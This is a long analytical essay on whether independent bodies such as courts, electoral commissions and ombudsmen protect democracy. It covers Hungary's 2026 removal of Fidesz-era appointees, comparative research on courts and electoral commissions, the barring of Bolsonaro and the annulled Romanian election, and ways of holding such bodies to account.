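According to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, the government says it had to act because Fidesz had arranged the constitution so that even a party with two thirds of parliament could not carry out the reforms it had promised. A good argument for this position is that if no new majority may remove its predecessor's appointees, a party that expects to lose has a strong incentive to fill the independent bodies with loyalists on twelve-year terms, who can keep blocking its opponents after it loses.

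Fidesz replies that parliament already had a lawful way to remove a president. Fidesz MP Balázs Hidvéghi told an interviewer that Tisza could have started proceedings against Sulyok if he had broken the law, and that it wrote a rule for one man because he had not (Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026)). This argument is weaker than it sounds because the Constitutional Court, which Polt still led in July, decides whether to remove an impeached president. Still, Tisza did not draw up a charge that Sulyok could have answered.

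The more serious worry is that the next government will do the same, since any party with two thirds of the seats can call its predecessor's appointees puppets. Magyar said on election night that the size of his victory made the change of government a change of regime, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026). Orbán had similarly described his own landslide in 2010 as a revolution at the ballot box. If every landslide entitles the winner to replace independent officials, those officials are protected only from weaker governments, which threaten them least.

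Péter Hack, a Hungarian law professor, offers a test that avoids both dangers. In a post that Magyar Nemzet reported, he argued that people who obtained an office by breaching the rule of law cannot complain when they lose it irregularly, because the same standard should govern entering an office and leaving it. Parliament elected Sulyok under practically the same rules as every president since 1990, so by Hack's test Tisza was wrong to remove him, however partial he was. The test is harder to apply to the constitutional judges. Fidesz used lawful votes to change how they were chosen, so there was no breach in the narrow sense, but the changes took away the opposition's say in the choice.

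Hack's test also gives parties the right incentive, because only a party that bends the rules of appointment puts its appointees at risk. Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), published two days after the vote, reaches the opposite conclusion about Sulyok. It finds that his apparent partiality and his failure to respond consistently to earlier illiberal changes justified removing him as an exceptional and temporary step. But opponents could say much the same of nearly any president who owes the job to one party.

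### Telling repair from capture

The clearest sign of repair would be for the new majority to give up its power to choose guardians alone, and Tisza has not done so. On 15 September parliament elected five new constitutional judges, all Tisza nominees, by 137 votes to 6. Fidesz had announced that it would not take part, and its members walked out, so Tisza can fairly say that its main opponent refused a role. But the far-right party Mi Hazánk did take part, and a parliamentary committee rejected all five of its candidates, as ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reports.

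The new judges are law professors, senior judges and the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch, surely a better choice than a former defence minister. One of them, Nóra Chronowski, told the committee that she would count annulling a law as proof that the constitutional transformation had worked. Tisza also cut the judges' terms back to nine years and let them elect their own president again (Kovács (2026), in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). Counting Hende's replacement, it has chosen six of the fifteen judges, and the other nine date from Fidesz's years in power. Fidesz went much further after 2010, but Tisza has kept the appointment system that allowed it to.

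Individual findings of misconduct would also help, because officials would then be removed for what they did rather than for who appointed them. Hungary has made none in these removals. After the amendment passed, a minister wrote that Polt would have to account for his actions before a new asset-recovery office, and Polt protested that the minister had named no specific offence or evidence. There may well be a case against him over the investigations he failed to pursue, but an age limit removed him without that case being proven, and it removed three other judges too.

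A repair should also rest on general rules that constrain the people who write them. The clause ending Sulyok's term applied only to him. The Sixteenth Amendment, which parliament had passed earlier, limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts back to 1990, so at present it excludes only Orbán. The twelve-year limit on members of parliament, which will apply from the 2030 election, affects half of the members of the opposition groups and nobody in Tisza's group, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026). These limits will bind Magyar and his colleagues too if they last long enough. But the argument for restoration does not cover them, because Orbán and the opposition's members are not captured guardians, and voters had just shown that they could remove them without help.

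Hungary held no referendum on the amendment, so voters never approved the removals directly. The Fundamental Law forbids referendums on its own amendment, though Tisza had the votes to change that too. The government published its draft on 22 June and allowed five days for comment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) pointed out that even ordinary bills require eight days. The committee had opposed Orbán's government for years, which gives its criticism weight. Human Rights Watch's *Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to undo Fidesz's appointments but asked it to respect due process and take time to consult. Tisza's manifesto had promised to end Sulyok's term, so voters had some notice, but they were also voting on corruption, hospitals and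 Orbán himself.

Outside review came too late to affect the result. On 29 May Sulyok asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The commission first treated the case as urgent, then moved it to its ordinary procedure, and sent a delegation to Budapest at the end of October. Meanwhile, the government asked it to consider the planned new constitution as well. As of 27 November it had given no opinion and expected to adopt one on 11 or 12 December (Sereg 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*), almost five months after Sulyok left. The opinion will not be binding. The European Commission has said that it will assess the amendment as part of Hungary's wider reforms (Népszava, *Az Európai Bizottság figyeli Magyarország tevékenységét a jogállamiság helyreállítására*). That approach is sensible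 if the reforms succeed, but it makes any single step easy to excuse.

The best evidence for repair is the conduct of the president Tisza chose. In August parliament elected the only candidate, András Baka, a judge whom Fidesz had forced out in 2011, to succeed Sulyok. Baka then nominated Zoltán Szathmáry, a lawyer from the prosecution service, as prosecutor general without consulting Tisza. Parliament rejected Szathmáry by 138 votes to none, with one abstention. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wahl des Oberstaatsanwalts im Parlament gescheitert* reports that Baka called this a sign that democracy was working and said he would keep choosing candidates without asking the parties. The nomination shows that Baka acts independently of Tisza, though the party can still reject any prosecutor it dislikes.

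The planned new constitution would let Tisza restore the pre-2010 rule that gave each party an equal voice in nominating constitutional judges. Tisza's six judges would keep their seats, but the party would have to give up choosing the next ones alone while it still has the votes to do so.

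## Whether independent bodies protect democracy or provoke backlash

Guarantor institutions in Hungary and Thailand failed in opposite ways. Orbán's appointees rarely obstructed him, while Thai judges removed elected governments. Both countries attract attention because their institutions failed, so they cannot show how independent bodies usually perform. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many countries and by asking citizens how they react when politicians weaken a court or commission.

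### Electoral commissions and honest elections

A country can have a ministry run its elections, give the job to a commission that is independent of the executive and manages its own budget, or combine the two. Van Ham and Lindberg (2015), in *When Guardians Matter Most*, compared these three models worldwide. They measured election quality with data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that asks experts on each country to rate its institutions. The experts scored elections from 0, where the official result had little to do with what people wanted, to 4, where the errors were largely unintentional and had no serious effect.

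Elections under independent commissions scored lower on average. Among free countries, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other differences between the countries. Earlier studies found that independent commissions helped in Latin America and Africa but made little difference, or even did harm, worldwide. Van Ham and Lindberg attribute these conflicting findings to differences between established and transitional democracies, and between well and badly governed countries.

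The low average probably has more to do with which countries adopt these commissions than with what the commissions do. Twenty countries changed their model between 2006 and 2014, and sixteen of them moved towards formal independence. These included New Zealand and Tunisia, but also Syria and Cuba, where no commission could have made the elections free.

Even a commission that always helps can look harmful when countries with commissions are compared with countries without them. Suppose a commission raises any country's score by half a point. Ten troubled countries that would otherwise score 1 adopt a commission and reach 1.5, while ten stable countries that score 3.5 leave elections to a ministry. The countries with commissions still score two points lower than the others.

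Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved* (2019) reports that elections are of significantly higher quality where the electoral body can operate independently of the government in practice, and that this practical independence is only weakly related to the body's formal design. But the comparison has a selection problem, because a government that leaves its commission alone might have held a fair election anyway. The ratings may also exaggerate the link, since V-Dem asks its experts about both the commission and the election, and an expert who thinks the election was clean will tend to think well of the people who ran it.

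Voters do not necessarily trust elections more when an independent body runs them. *Electoral institutions and popular confidence in electoral processes* (Birch 2008) analysed voter surveys from 28 elections and found that confidence was higher where seats matched votes and where the state funded parties, but lower where the electoral body was formally independent. Klassen's thesis, which used surveys from several regions, also often found that voters thought elections less fair under independent bodies. He thinks this is most probably because many of these bodies operate in fairly authoritarian countries. By contrast, IFES's *Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections* found that people in 18 Latin American countries tended to have more confidence in electoral bodies that were independent, non-partisan and professional.

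These findings may be compatible. Countries often set up an electoral commission because the public distrusts the vote count, as Mexico did, and people may come to trust the commission long before they trust the politicians competing in the elections it runs. The evidence does not support the idea that a constitutional clause will produce honest elections, or public trust in them, unless the government tolerates the commission's decisions.

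### Courts and the survival of democracy

*How democracies prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021), the best large comparison of what stops democratic backsliding, found evidence that courts help. It covered democracies from 1900 to 2019 and counted an episode of decline when V-Dem's index of electoral democracy fell by at least 0.1 in total. In any given year, a democracy that was not already declining had about a 2 per cent chance of starting to. But of the 84 episodes that had finished by the end of 2019, only 19 stopped before democracy broke down.

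Countries with stronger judicial constraints were less likely to start declining, and more likely to avoid breakdown if they did. The index of these constraints runs from 0 to 1 and measures how independent judges are and how far the government respects their rulings and the constitution. In the probit model, a declining democracy's chance of surviving the year is Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* rises by 1.89 for each point on the index. On average, about 86 per cent of declining democracies survived a given year, which corresponds to *z* = 1.06. By a rough calculation, a country that scored 0.3 lower on the index would have a chance of Φ(1.06 − 0.57), or about 69 per cent.

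Oversight by legislatures and government agencies had no significant association with either outcome. This is the nearest the study comes to measuring auditors, ombudsmen and anti-corruption agencies, so the result gives people less reason to expect much from them. But the index combines agencies with parliaments, and a good auditor would hardly affect the score of a country whose parliament obeyed the government. Nobody has shown that guarantors outside the courts stop a determined government, but this study could easily have missed such an effect.

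The result for courts also has a selection problem, because a government that obeys judges is, almost by definition, one that has not yet decided to ignore the constitution. The study used each country's score from the year before, which helps, and controlled for wealth and past experience of democracy. It still makes no firm causal claims, and Ginsburg's insurance theory gives good reason for that caution. If politicians create strong courts where the parties are evenly matched, then the balance between parties could explain both the strong courts and the survival of democracy, since no party is strong enough to take over.

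When a government undermines democracy, it usually weakens courts and legislative oversight first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. Leaders who plan to stay in power evidently think the courts are worth attacking. But this order also means that the government often controls the courts by the time elections need protection, as it did in Hungary.

*What halts democratic erosion* (Laebens and Lührmann 2021) presents case studies of Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where leaders eroded democracy but it survived. No single institution was enough to stop the erosion in any of them. It stopped when limits such as judicial independence or presidential term limits coincided with economic trouble or outrage over corruption, so that the leader faced pressure from the public and from other politicians or judges at the same time. Because the paper covers only countries where democracy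 survived, it cannot show that this combination always works. The pattern does fit the larger study, where courts help but rarely seem to be sufficient.

### Whether voters defend the checks

Judges and commissioners cannot force a government to obey them, so their power depends on whether it expects consequences for ignoring them. Democratic Audit and V-Dem measure how institutions behave, whereas survey researchers have tried to measure whether voters would punish a government for ignoring them.

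*Standing up for democracy* (Mazepus and Toshkov, 2022) uses a 2012 survey of 48,563 people in 26 European countries. People rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for democracy that courts could stop the government exceeding its authority, and that opposition parties and the media could criticise it. Those who felt close to a party in government gave these checks less importance than those who felt close to a losing party, but gave free and fair elections more. People who were more satisfied with the economy also gave the checks less importance.

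Committed supporters of losing parties valued checks more than everybody else. Government supporters were not unusually hostile to checks, since their answers were much like those of non-voters and of people who had voted without feeling close to any party.

Survey answers cannot show whether losing an election makes people value checks on government or whether people who value them choose losing parties. So Mazepus and Toshkov ran an experiment in Ukraine in June 2020 with 577 adults from larger towns. Each read a story about a fairly elected government that changed how judges were appointed, on the grounds that the previous regime had installed the current ones. Tisza says much the same about Fidesz's appointees in Hungary. Depending on the version, the winning party was the reader's own, one the reader opposed, or unnamed, and the economy either improved or stayed the same.

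People who read that a party they opposed had won rated the government and its reform half a point to one point lower on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. Those whose own party had won found the reform no more acceptable or justified than those who read about an unnamed party, though they were more willing to vote for the government again. A growing economy made the reform more acceptable. On average, readers were fairly accepting of the reform, rating it around 4.8 out of 7, which suggests that an argument about undoing the last government's appointments persuades many people whether or not it is honest.

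Other experiments are more hopeful. In *Citizens' Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend offered people in nine European countries a choice of judicial reforms, and even supporters of the government tended to reject those that would give it more power over the courts. A Polish experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power* (2026), concluded that citizens are "rather vigilant" about changes to checks and balances. *The Costs of Court Curbing*, by Driscoll and Nelson, found some evidence that voters in the United States punish politicians for attacking courts, mostly among people who already thought highly of the court. The effect was weaker when the politician belonged to the voter's own party.

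People can reject a reform in a survey without giving anything up. In November 2025 about 64 per cent of Californian voters chose to replace the congressional map drawn by their independent commission with one that favoured the Democrats, who govern the state. Texas Republicans had just redrawn their own map to gain seats, so Californians had a better excuse than most. Still, they were willing to override a commission that the state's voters had created as soon as it put their party at a disadvantage.

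Public support also depends on how people see the body under attack. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll 2025) used survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland, and found that a court can help citizens punish an executive for breaking the constitution, but only if they think the court is independent. Voters can learn from a ruling that the government has broken the rules, but they have no reason to believe it if they think the government or its enemies control the judges. A captured court therefore loses this influence even when it occasionally rules correctly. In Turkey, Hungary and Poland, public trust in the judiciary fell after populist governments attacked the courts, so a government can weaken this check and then cite the public's distrust as a reason for further attacks.

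Few of these surveys ask whether people want unelected experts to hold power. In 2017, 7,357 people in seven European countries each chose between two ways of making policy on an issue such as climate change, immigration or taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if independent experts designed the policy instead of the government, and 9 points more likely if experts carried it out instead of a parliamentary committee. Giving experts the final decision instead of parliament made no significant difference overall, though it added about 7.5 points on climate change. Putting the final decision to a referendum added about 5 points.

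The public thus seems comfortable with experts who prepare and implement decisions, and divided about experts who make them. But nobody asked respondents about experts who cancel a decision that voters or parliament have made. Brazil and Romania provide some evidence of how people react when this happens.

### Brazil: barring a former president

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs the country's elections and judges disputes about them. Its seven members are three Supreme Court judges, two judges from the next-highest court, and two lawyers whom the president picks from a list drawn up by the Supreme Court. President Jair Bolsonaro spent much of his term claiming that the country's electronic voting machines were open to fraud. In October 2022 he lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 49.1 per cent to 50.9. The court published the result within hours, and the speaker of the lower house, an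 ally of Bolsonaro, accepted it that night. When Bolsonaro's party asked the court to discard votes cast on older machines, it refused and fined the party's coalition about 23 million reais.

On 30 June 2023 Brazil's electoral court voted five to two to bar Bolsonaro from office until 2030. In July 2022 he had summoned foreign ambassadors to his official residence and attacked the voting system without evidence, while state television broadcast the speech. The judges held that he had abused his office and the public media to help his campaign. Bolsonaro had appointed one of the dissenters, Kassio Nunes Marques, to the Supreme Court. Lula had appointed two of the majority, both lawyers, to the electoral court the month before. Without them the vote would still have been three to two, but a president should not be able to choose judges for his rival's case.

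One argument for the ruling is that the court applied a rule elected politicians had written. The eight-year ban comes from the Clean Slate Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after more than a million citizens signed a petition for it. The facts were also public, since anyone could watch the speech. The penalty is harder to defend, because voters had already heard Bolsonaro's claims about the voting machines and narrowly rejected him, and the ban prevented them from considering him again in 2026.

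Anger at the judges had already turned violent before the ban, when Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidential palace on 8 January 2023. The ban provoked no comparable attack, and it did not obviously weaken his movement. His Liberal Party received more votes for mayor than any other party in the first round of the October 2024 municipal elections. But Bolsonaro had only joined the party in late 2021, so its gains since the previous local elections partly reflect politicians who followed him into it.

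The criminal case makes the ban's effect even harder to isolate. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup and sentenced him to more than 27 years. That conviction would have kept him off the 2026 ballot even without the electoral court's decision. In December he named his son Flávio as the movement's candidate, a substitution similar to the one Félix Salgado's family made in Guerrero.

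Brazil is also one of the better examples of independent bodies protecting democracy. Its decline was one of twelve still under way when Boese and colleagues' count ended in 2019, and its democracy survived Bolsonaro's presidency. Evidence at the coup trial covered a draft decree that would have let the government intervene in the electoral court, and the former heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to support his plans. The court's quick and credible count gave them, and the politicians who recognised Lula, a result they could rely on. If the commanders had agreed, the judges could not have stopped the coup, which is what Laebens and Lührmann would expect.

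### Romania: annulling a presidential election

Romania's Constitutional Court went further than Brazil's judges by cancelling a vote that had already taken place. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had barely registered in polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 2 December the court confirmed the result. Two days later the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified intelligence reports that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok, paid promotion by influencers, and signs of Russian methods. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, with Romanians abroad already voting in the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative.

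The Venice Commission published an urgent report on such annulments in January 2025, at the request of the president of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. It declined to judge the Romanian decision on its facts, but it set out general standards that the ruling did not easily meet. It said a court should cancel an election on its own initiative only in exceptional circumstances that the law clearly regulates. The ruling should identify the violations and the evidence for them, and should not rest on classified intelligence alone, because candidates and voters cannot check it. The commission also thought it especially hard to prove that online campaigning had changed a result.

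Later reporting showed why open evidence matters. In December 2024 the investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was then part of the government. The party said it had not meant to help Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to seize power after the annulment, and described a broad Russian influence operation. He denies wrongdoing. If a trial proves the prosecutors right, the court's suspicion will look much better founded, but the judges did not have that evidence when they ruled.

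The judges' independence was also open to question. Parliament chooses six of the nine, and the president chooses three. The leading governing party, the Social Democrats, had missed the run-off by 2,740 votes, and an annulment gave it another chance. This conflict of interest was worse than Brazil's, although the judges had different patrons and voted unanimously. In the new election, the governing parties' joint candidate again finished third.

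In March 2025 the election authorities refused to register Georgescu for the new vote, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Most of Georgescu's support went to George Simion, leader of the nationalist Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), who had run against him in 2024.

| First round | November 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | 22.9% | Not allowed to run |
| George Simion | 13.9% | 41.0% |
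| Both nationalists together | 36.8% | 41.0% |
| Their votes | 3.40 million | 3.86 million |
| Turnout | 52.6% | 53.2% |

The nationalist vote therefore rose by about 4 points, or 460,000 votes, after the court cancelled the first election and removed its winner. This is consistent with a backlash, but the rise was small and continued a longer trend. AUR alone won 9 per cent in the 2020 parliamentary election, and in December 2024, a few days before the annulment, three nationalist parties together won about 32 per cent. Inflation and an unpopular coalition could easily account for another 4 points. The table may also understate the nationalist vote in 2025, since Victor Ponta, a former prime minister who courted the same voters, won 13 per cent.

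Simion lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 per cent to 53.6. Turnout rose to nearly 65 per cent, and many of the extra voters evidently wanted to stop him. So the annulment did not lead to a nationalist presidency, as some critics had feared, but it also did not persuade the nationalists' voters that the system was fair. AUR led the polls later in 2025, when the new government was raising taxes and cutting spending. By then the American vice-president, JD Vance, had made Romania his main example of European elites who fear their own voters.

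Thailand gives the same impression, since votes for the programme of the first progressive party dissolved there more than doubled in four years. Courts seem able to remove a leader but not the demand he satisfied. None of these cases proves that the court's intervention increased the demand, but voters who lost their candidate had a legitimate complaint whether or not it did.

### Crowds in defence of independent bodies

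Very large crowds have also protested in defence of independent bodies. In July 2017 Poles demonstrated in many towns against bills that would have let the government replace most of the Supreme Court. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, vetoed two of the three bills but signed revised versions in December. From January 2023 Israelis marched every week against a plan to give the government control of judicial appointments and limit the courts. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended the plan in March, after a general strike. Parliament passed one part of it in July, which the Supreme Court annulled by eight votes to seven. In March 2025, with the country at war, parliament nevertheless gave politicians more influence over choosing judges.

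Mexicans marched for the INE in November 2022 and February 2023, and the Supreme Court later annulled the law they opposed. Yet in June 2024 nearly 60 per cent of voters chose Claudia Sheinbaum, whose party, Morena, had proposed the law. The marches fit Mazepus and Toshkov's finding that opposition supporters care most about checks on government. These supporters can therefore fill a city square and still lose the next election. There was no march of similar size for the transparency institute when Morena abolished it later that year, perhaps because few people knew what it did.

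Ukraine in 2025 fits this pattern less well. On 22 July parliament placed the country's anti-corruption bureau and its specialised prosecutors under the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day. Thousands of people, many of them young, protested in Kyiv and other cities despite the war, and the European Union warned that the law endangered Ukraine's bid to join. Nine days later parliament restored the bodies' independence by 331 votes to none. That November the bureau exposed a kickback scheme at the state nuclear company. Two ministers lost their posts, and the president's chief of staff resigned.

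The Ukrainian protests are the clearest case of the public saving an independent agency, and the agency then did the job people had defended it for. The protests worked quickly, had the support of an outside power, and did not divide citizens along party lines. The Polish and Israeli protests delayed their governments for months or years, which matters if an election comes in the meantime, but they did not change the governments' aims.

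### A study that could settle more

To test whether legal independence improves elections, researchers need places that are alike except for the law. American states come closer to this than countries do. Voters in Arizona, California and Michigan gave independent commissions the power to draw electoral districts, while Ohio voters rejected a similar proposal in 2024 by 54 per cent to 46. States where such a proposal barely passed should resemble those where it barely failed, so researchers could compare their later elections with little risk that any difference arose because better-run states were more likely to adopt commissions. There are still too few close votes for a precise answer, and even a precise answer would apply to district maps, not to governments willing to jail their opponents.

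Researchers could measure backlash better in Brazil, where seven-member regional electoral courts rule on many local candidates under the same Clean Slate Act that barred Bolsonaro. Some candidates lose by four votes to three and others survive by the same margin. If the two groups are otherwise similar, later differences between their towns would show how a ban affects the party's vote, turnout and trust in the courts. Researchers would have to check that judges do not treat popular candidates differently. They should also interview the same voters before and after each ruling, to distinguish existing supporters who are angry about the ruling from people who began supporting the party after it.

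The answer might still not apply to presidents. A mayor's supporters can usually find another candidate with similar policies, but Bolsonaro's and Georgescu's supporters saw the bans as judgments on themselves. Only a handful of democracies have barred a leading presidential candidate, mostly for different reasons, so there may never be enough cases to measure the usual effect of this power, the most drastic these bodies have.

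## How independent bodies can be held to account

An independent body that can bar a leading candidate may do harm that no later election can repair, so someone has to be able to correct it. But whoever does so could also be partisan, lazy or corrupt, and would then need an overseer too, and so on without end. The usual wording of the problem, "who will guard the guards themselves?", comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who was writing about men hired to keep wives faithful.

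In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argued that a limited number of guardians can be enough to enforce a rule, even though guardians themselves need guarding. On his account, a rule holds when people find breaking it less attractive than keeping it. Some officials are honest and have enough standing to discipline others. Some expose wrongdoing because it helps their careers. Voters can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corruption further down. As a special case, Hurwicz described three guards who watch one another in a circle, with the first also watching a treasure.

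### Three bodies that watch one another

Suppose an auditor checks a court's accounts, the court reviews an anti-corruption agency's decisions, and the agency investigates the auditor. The head of each body can take a bribe worth 10. The body that watches her detects a bribe with probability *p*, in which case she is dismissed and loses 30. Taking the bribe is worth 10 − 30*p* on average, which is negative when *p* is above one third. The three bodies can therefore deter bribery without a fourth to oversee them, even if each misses half of all bribes.

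The circle fails if the three heads agree to ignore one another's bribes. Then *p* is zero and each of them gains 10. If the head of the agency exposed the auditor, she might win praise worth 4, but she would lose her own bribes because the court would no longer have a reason to protect her. So she keeps quiet, and to outsiders the circle looks just as it did when everyone was honest. Hurwicz wrote that the circle succeeds only if watching makes people behave truthfully. He also described a pact that broke. Staff at an agency shared their bribes with their supervisors, who passed a cut further up, until ambitious judicial officials set up a sting that advanced their own careers, which corresponds to a reward for exposure greater than 10 in the numerical example.

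Independent bodies that oversee one another can collude without bribery if one party has chosen all their leaders. In Orbán's Hungary, the prosecution service, the audit office and the Constitutional Court could check one another on paper, but Fidesz had picked the people who ran them. Mutual oversight offers real protection only if different people choose the leaders of each body, and it is safer still if journalists and complainants can see what those leaders do.

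An electoral commission protects citizens' votes, citizens elect parliament, and parliament questions the commission. This circle of accountability is weakest at parliament, because its members have a stake in the commission's decisions. Some places try to bypass parliament by letting voters elect the commission's overseers or by choosing citizens by lot to do the job.

### Answering for a decision and taking orders

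Institutions can hold one another to account without giving one another orders. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability from control. An official is accountable when she must answer for her conduct to a "forum" that can judge it and impose consequences. Control is broader because it also includes instructions given in advance. A minister who tells a commission which candidates to accept is controlling it, whereas a court that later asks for its reasons, and can reverse the decision, is holding it to account.

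Dismissal at will, which Chief Justice Roberts defended in *Slaughter*, lets a president hold commissioners to account but also threatens their independence. He can punish a commissioner for a bad decision or for a good one that hurts his party, and she knows this before she decides. Michael Gilbert, a law professor, told the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute that it is "hard to keep someone honest when that someone can fire you".

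Bovens's definition requires settling to whom each body answers, for what, by what process, and with what sanction. The answers usually differ across parts of a body's work. Mexico's INE answers to the electoral tribunal for the legality of barring a candidate, and the tribunal can restore the candidate. It answers to auditors for its spending, but they have no say over who may stand. Bovens calls this "the problem of many eyes", since each forum applies its own standards and a body that satisfies one may fail another. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A commission that publishes all its files makes accountability possible, but it is accountable only if someone can question it and act on the answers.

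Tarun Khaitan argues that a guarantor should be independent of people able and willing to frustrate the norm it protects, and accountable to people able and willing to secure it, such as opposition parties, civil society groups, independent media and international organisations. These groups will notice when a commission is too timid, although opposition parties may care less about the norm once they are in government. The same groups are much less likely to object when a commission is too zealous. An anti-corruption charity, for example, will rarely complain that too many ministers are under investigation. Khaitan's proposal is therefore good at correcting neglect but poor at correcting excess. People harmed by an overzealous decision need access to someone who also cares about other values, usually a court.

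### The usual mechanisms and where they fail

| Mechanism | Who asks the questions | What can follow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Anyone who reads them | Criticism or a lawsuit | Bodies seldom explain decisions not to act |
| Reports to parliament | Elected members | Hostile hearings, a smaller budget | Members may be under investigation themselves |
| Judicial review | A court, if someone sues | The court annuls the decision | Courts test legality, not good judgement |
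| Audit | The state auditor | Repayment or discipline | The auditor may answer to the government |
| Peer accreditation | Similar bodies abroad | Loss of international standing | Some governments do not care |
| Fixed term | Nobody | The official leaves on a set date | A bad official stays until then |
| Removal by supermajority | Parliament | Dismissal | One large party may be able to block it |

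Judicial review and the duty to give reasons protect better against wrongful accusations than against wrongful leniency, because a politician whom an agency wrongly spares will not demand its reasons or go to court. England has partly addressed this problem since 2013 by letting victims ask for a review when the prosecution service decides not to bring a charge. An anti-corruption agency could give the same right to people who report a bribe.

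Judges also limit how closely they review the decisions of independent bodies. Constitutionally Speaking's *The lessons learnt from the process to remove Busisiwe Mkhwebane from office* (2023) points out that South African courts cannot overturn an ombudsman's report merely because they disagree with its findings. This keeps judges from taking over the ombudsman's work, but it also means an unwise report can stand if it is lawful.

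Human rights commissions are unusual in that they answer to their counterparts abroad. A committee of their worldwide association reviews each accredited commission about every five years against the Paris Principles, standards of independence that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. An A rating gives a commission the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council. Thailand's commission lost its A rating in 2015, partly because of how the country selected its members, and regained it in 2022. No government can choose all the reviewers, which is an advantage over most domestic forums. But the reviewers know that their own commissions will also be reviewed, and a downgrade does little harm to a government that doesn't mind criticism.

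Fixed terms protect officials more than they hold them to account. An official with a renewable term has a reason to please whoever renews it, and one with a non-renewable term may still want another job from the government, as Sergio Moro's move from judging Lula to serving in Bolsonaro's cabinet suggests. The political scientist Daniel Gingerich recommends terms that do not line up with elections, so that a new government cannot replace every watchdog at once.

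Rules on dismissal work only if somebody enforces them. In the United States, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates fraud inside a government department. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals broke the law, but did not reinstate them.

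### South Africa: the same powers in different hands

South Africa's Public Protector has used strong powers both well and badly. The Constitutional Court's judgment on Jacob Zuma's residence, *EFF v Speaker of the National Assembly*, shows how a binding power can still be answerable. Chief Justice Mogoeng (2016) held that the Public Protector may choose between a recommendation and a binding remedy, depending on the complaint. Someone who receives a binding order may investigate whether it is correct, as Zuma did through his police minister. If they still disagree, they must ask a court to set the order aside and comply until it does.

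An earlier High Court ruling had let officials reject the Public Protector's findings if they had rational grounds. Mogoeng objected that this would apparently let the official under investigation decide whether his own grounds were rational. *The powers of the South African public protector*, a critical note on the case, argues that the Constitutional Court ignored the text and history of the constitution. The text gives this argument some support, because it lets ordinary legislation regulate the Public Protector's powers, and the statute mostly describes mediation, advice and referral to other authorities. Still, Mogoeng's rule puts the dispute before a judge instead of leaving it to the official under investigation, as the High Court's rule did.

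Busisiwe Mkhwebane succeeded Thuli Madonsela as South Africa's Public Protector in October 2016. In June 2017 she reported on the rescue of a private bank between 1985 and 1991, and told the chair of a parliamentary committee to start amending the constitution so that protecting the currency would no longer be the main purpose of the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank. The Reserve Bank, which is also constitutionally independent, challenged this in court and won. It checked another independent body, as a guard in Hurwicz's circle is supposed to, though it was also defending its own powers.

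In July 2019 the Constitutional Court of South Africa upheld an order that Mkhwebane personally pay 15 per cent of the Reserve Bank's legal costs. According to the court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2019), eight judges found that she had acted in bad faith, failed to disclose meetings with the president's office, and falsely claimed under oath to have relied on expert economic advice. Mogoeng dissented with one colleague, warning that such an order could ruin her financially. His concern was reasonable, since officials who fear bankruptcy may avoid powerful opponents, but the majority reserved the penalty for serious misconduct rather than honest error.

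Parliament took much longer. The opposition proposed her removal in December 2019, and a panel led by a retired judge found a case to answer in February 2021. An all-party committee then heard 24 witnesses. On 11 September 2023, weeks before her seven-year term ended, the Assembly voted by 318 to 43 to remove her for misconduct and incompetence (Parliament of the Republic of South Africa, 2023). Her office had spent 34 million rand on her lawyers, who brought several hopeless challenges, though Constitutionally Speaking allows that the litigation may also have made the process fairer.

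The voting rules help explain the delay. Appointing a Public Protector takes 240 of the Assembly's 400 votes, and removing one takes 267. When Mkhwebane was appointed, the African National Congress (ANC) held 249 seats, enough to appoint her alone but not to remove her. Yet the rule that kept Mkhwebane in office had also protected Madonsela. If a simple majority had been enough in 2014, the ANC, which was shielding Zuma, could have dismissed her on its own. Raising the threshold for appointment to two thirds would be better than lowering the threshold for removal, because any party that could appoint someone alone would also have enough votes to remove them.

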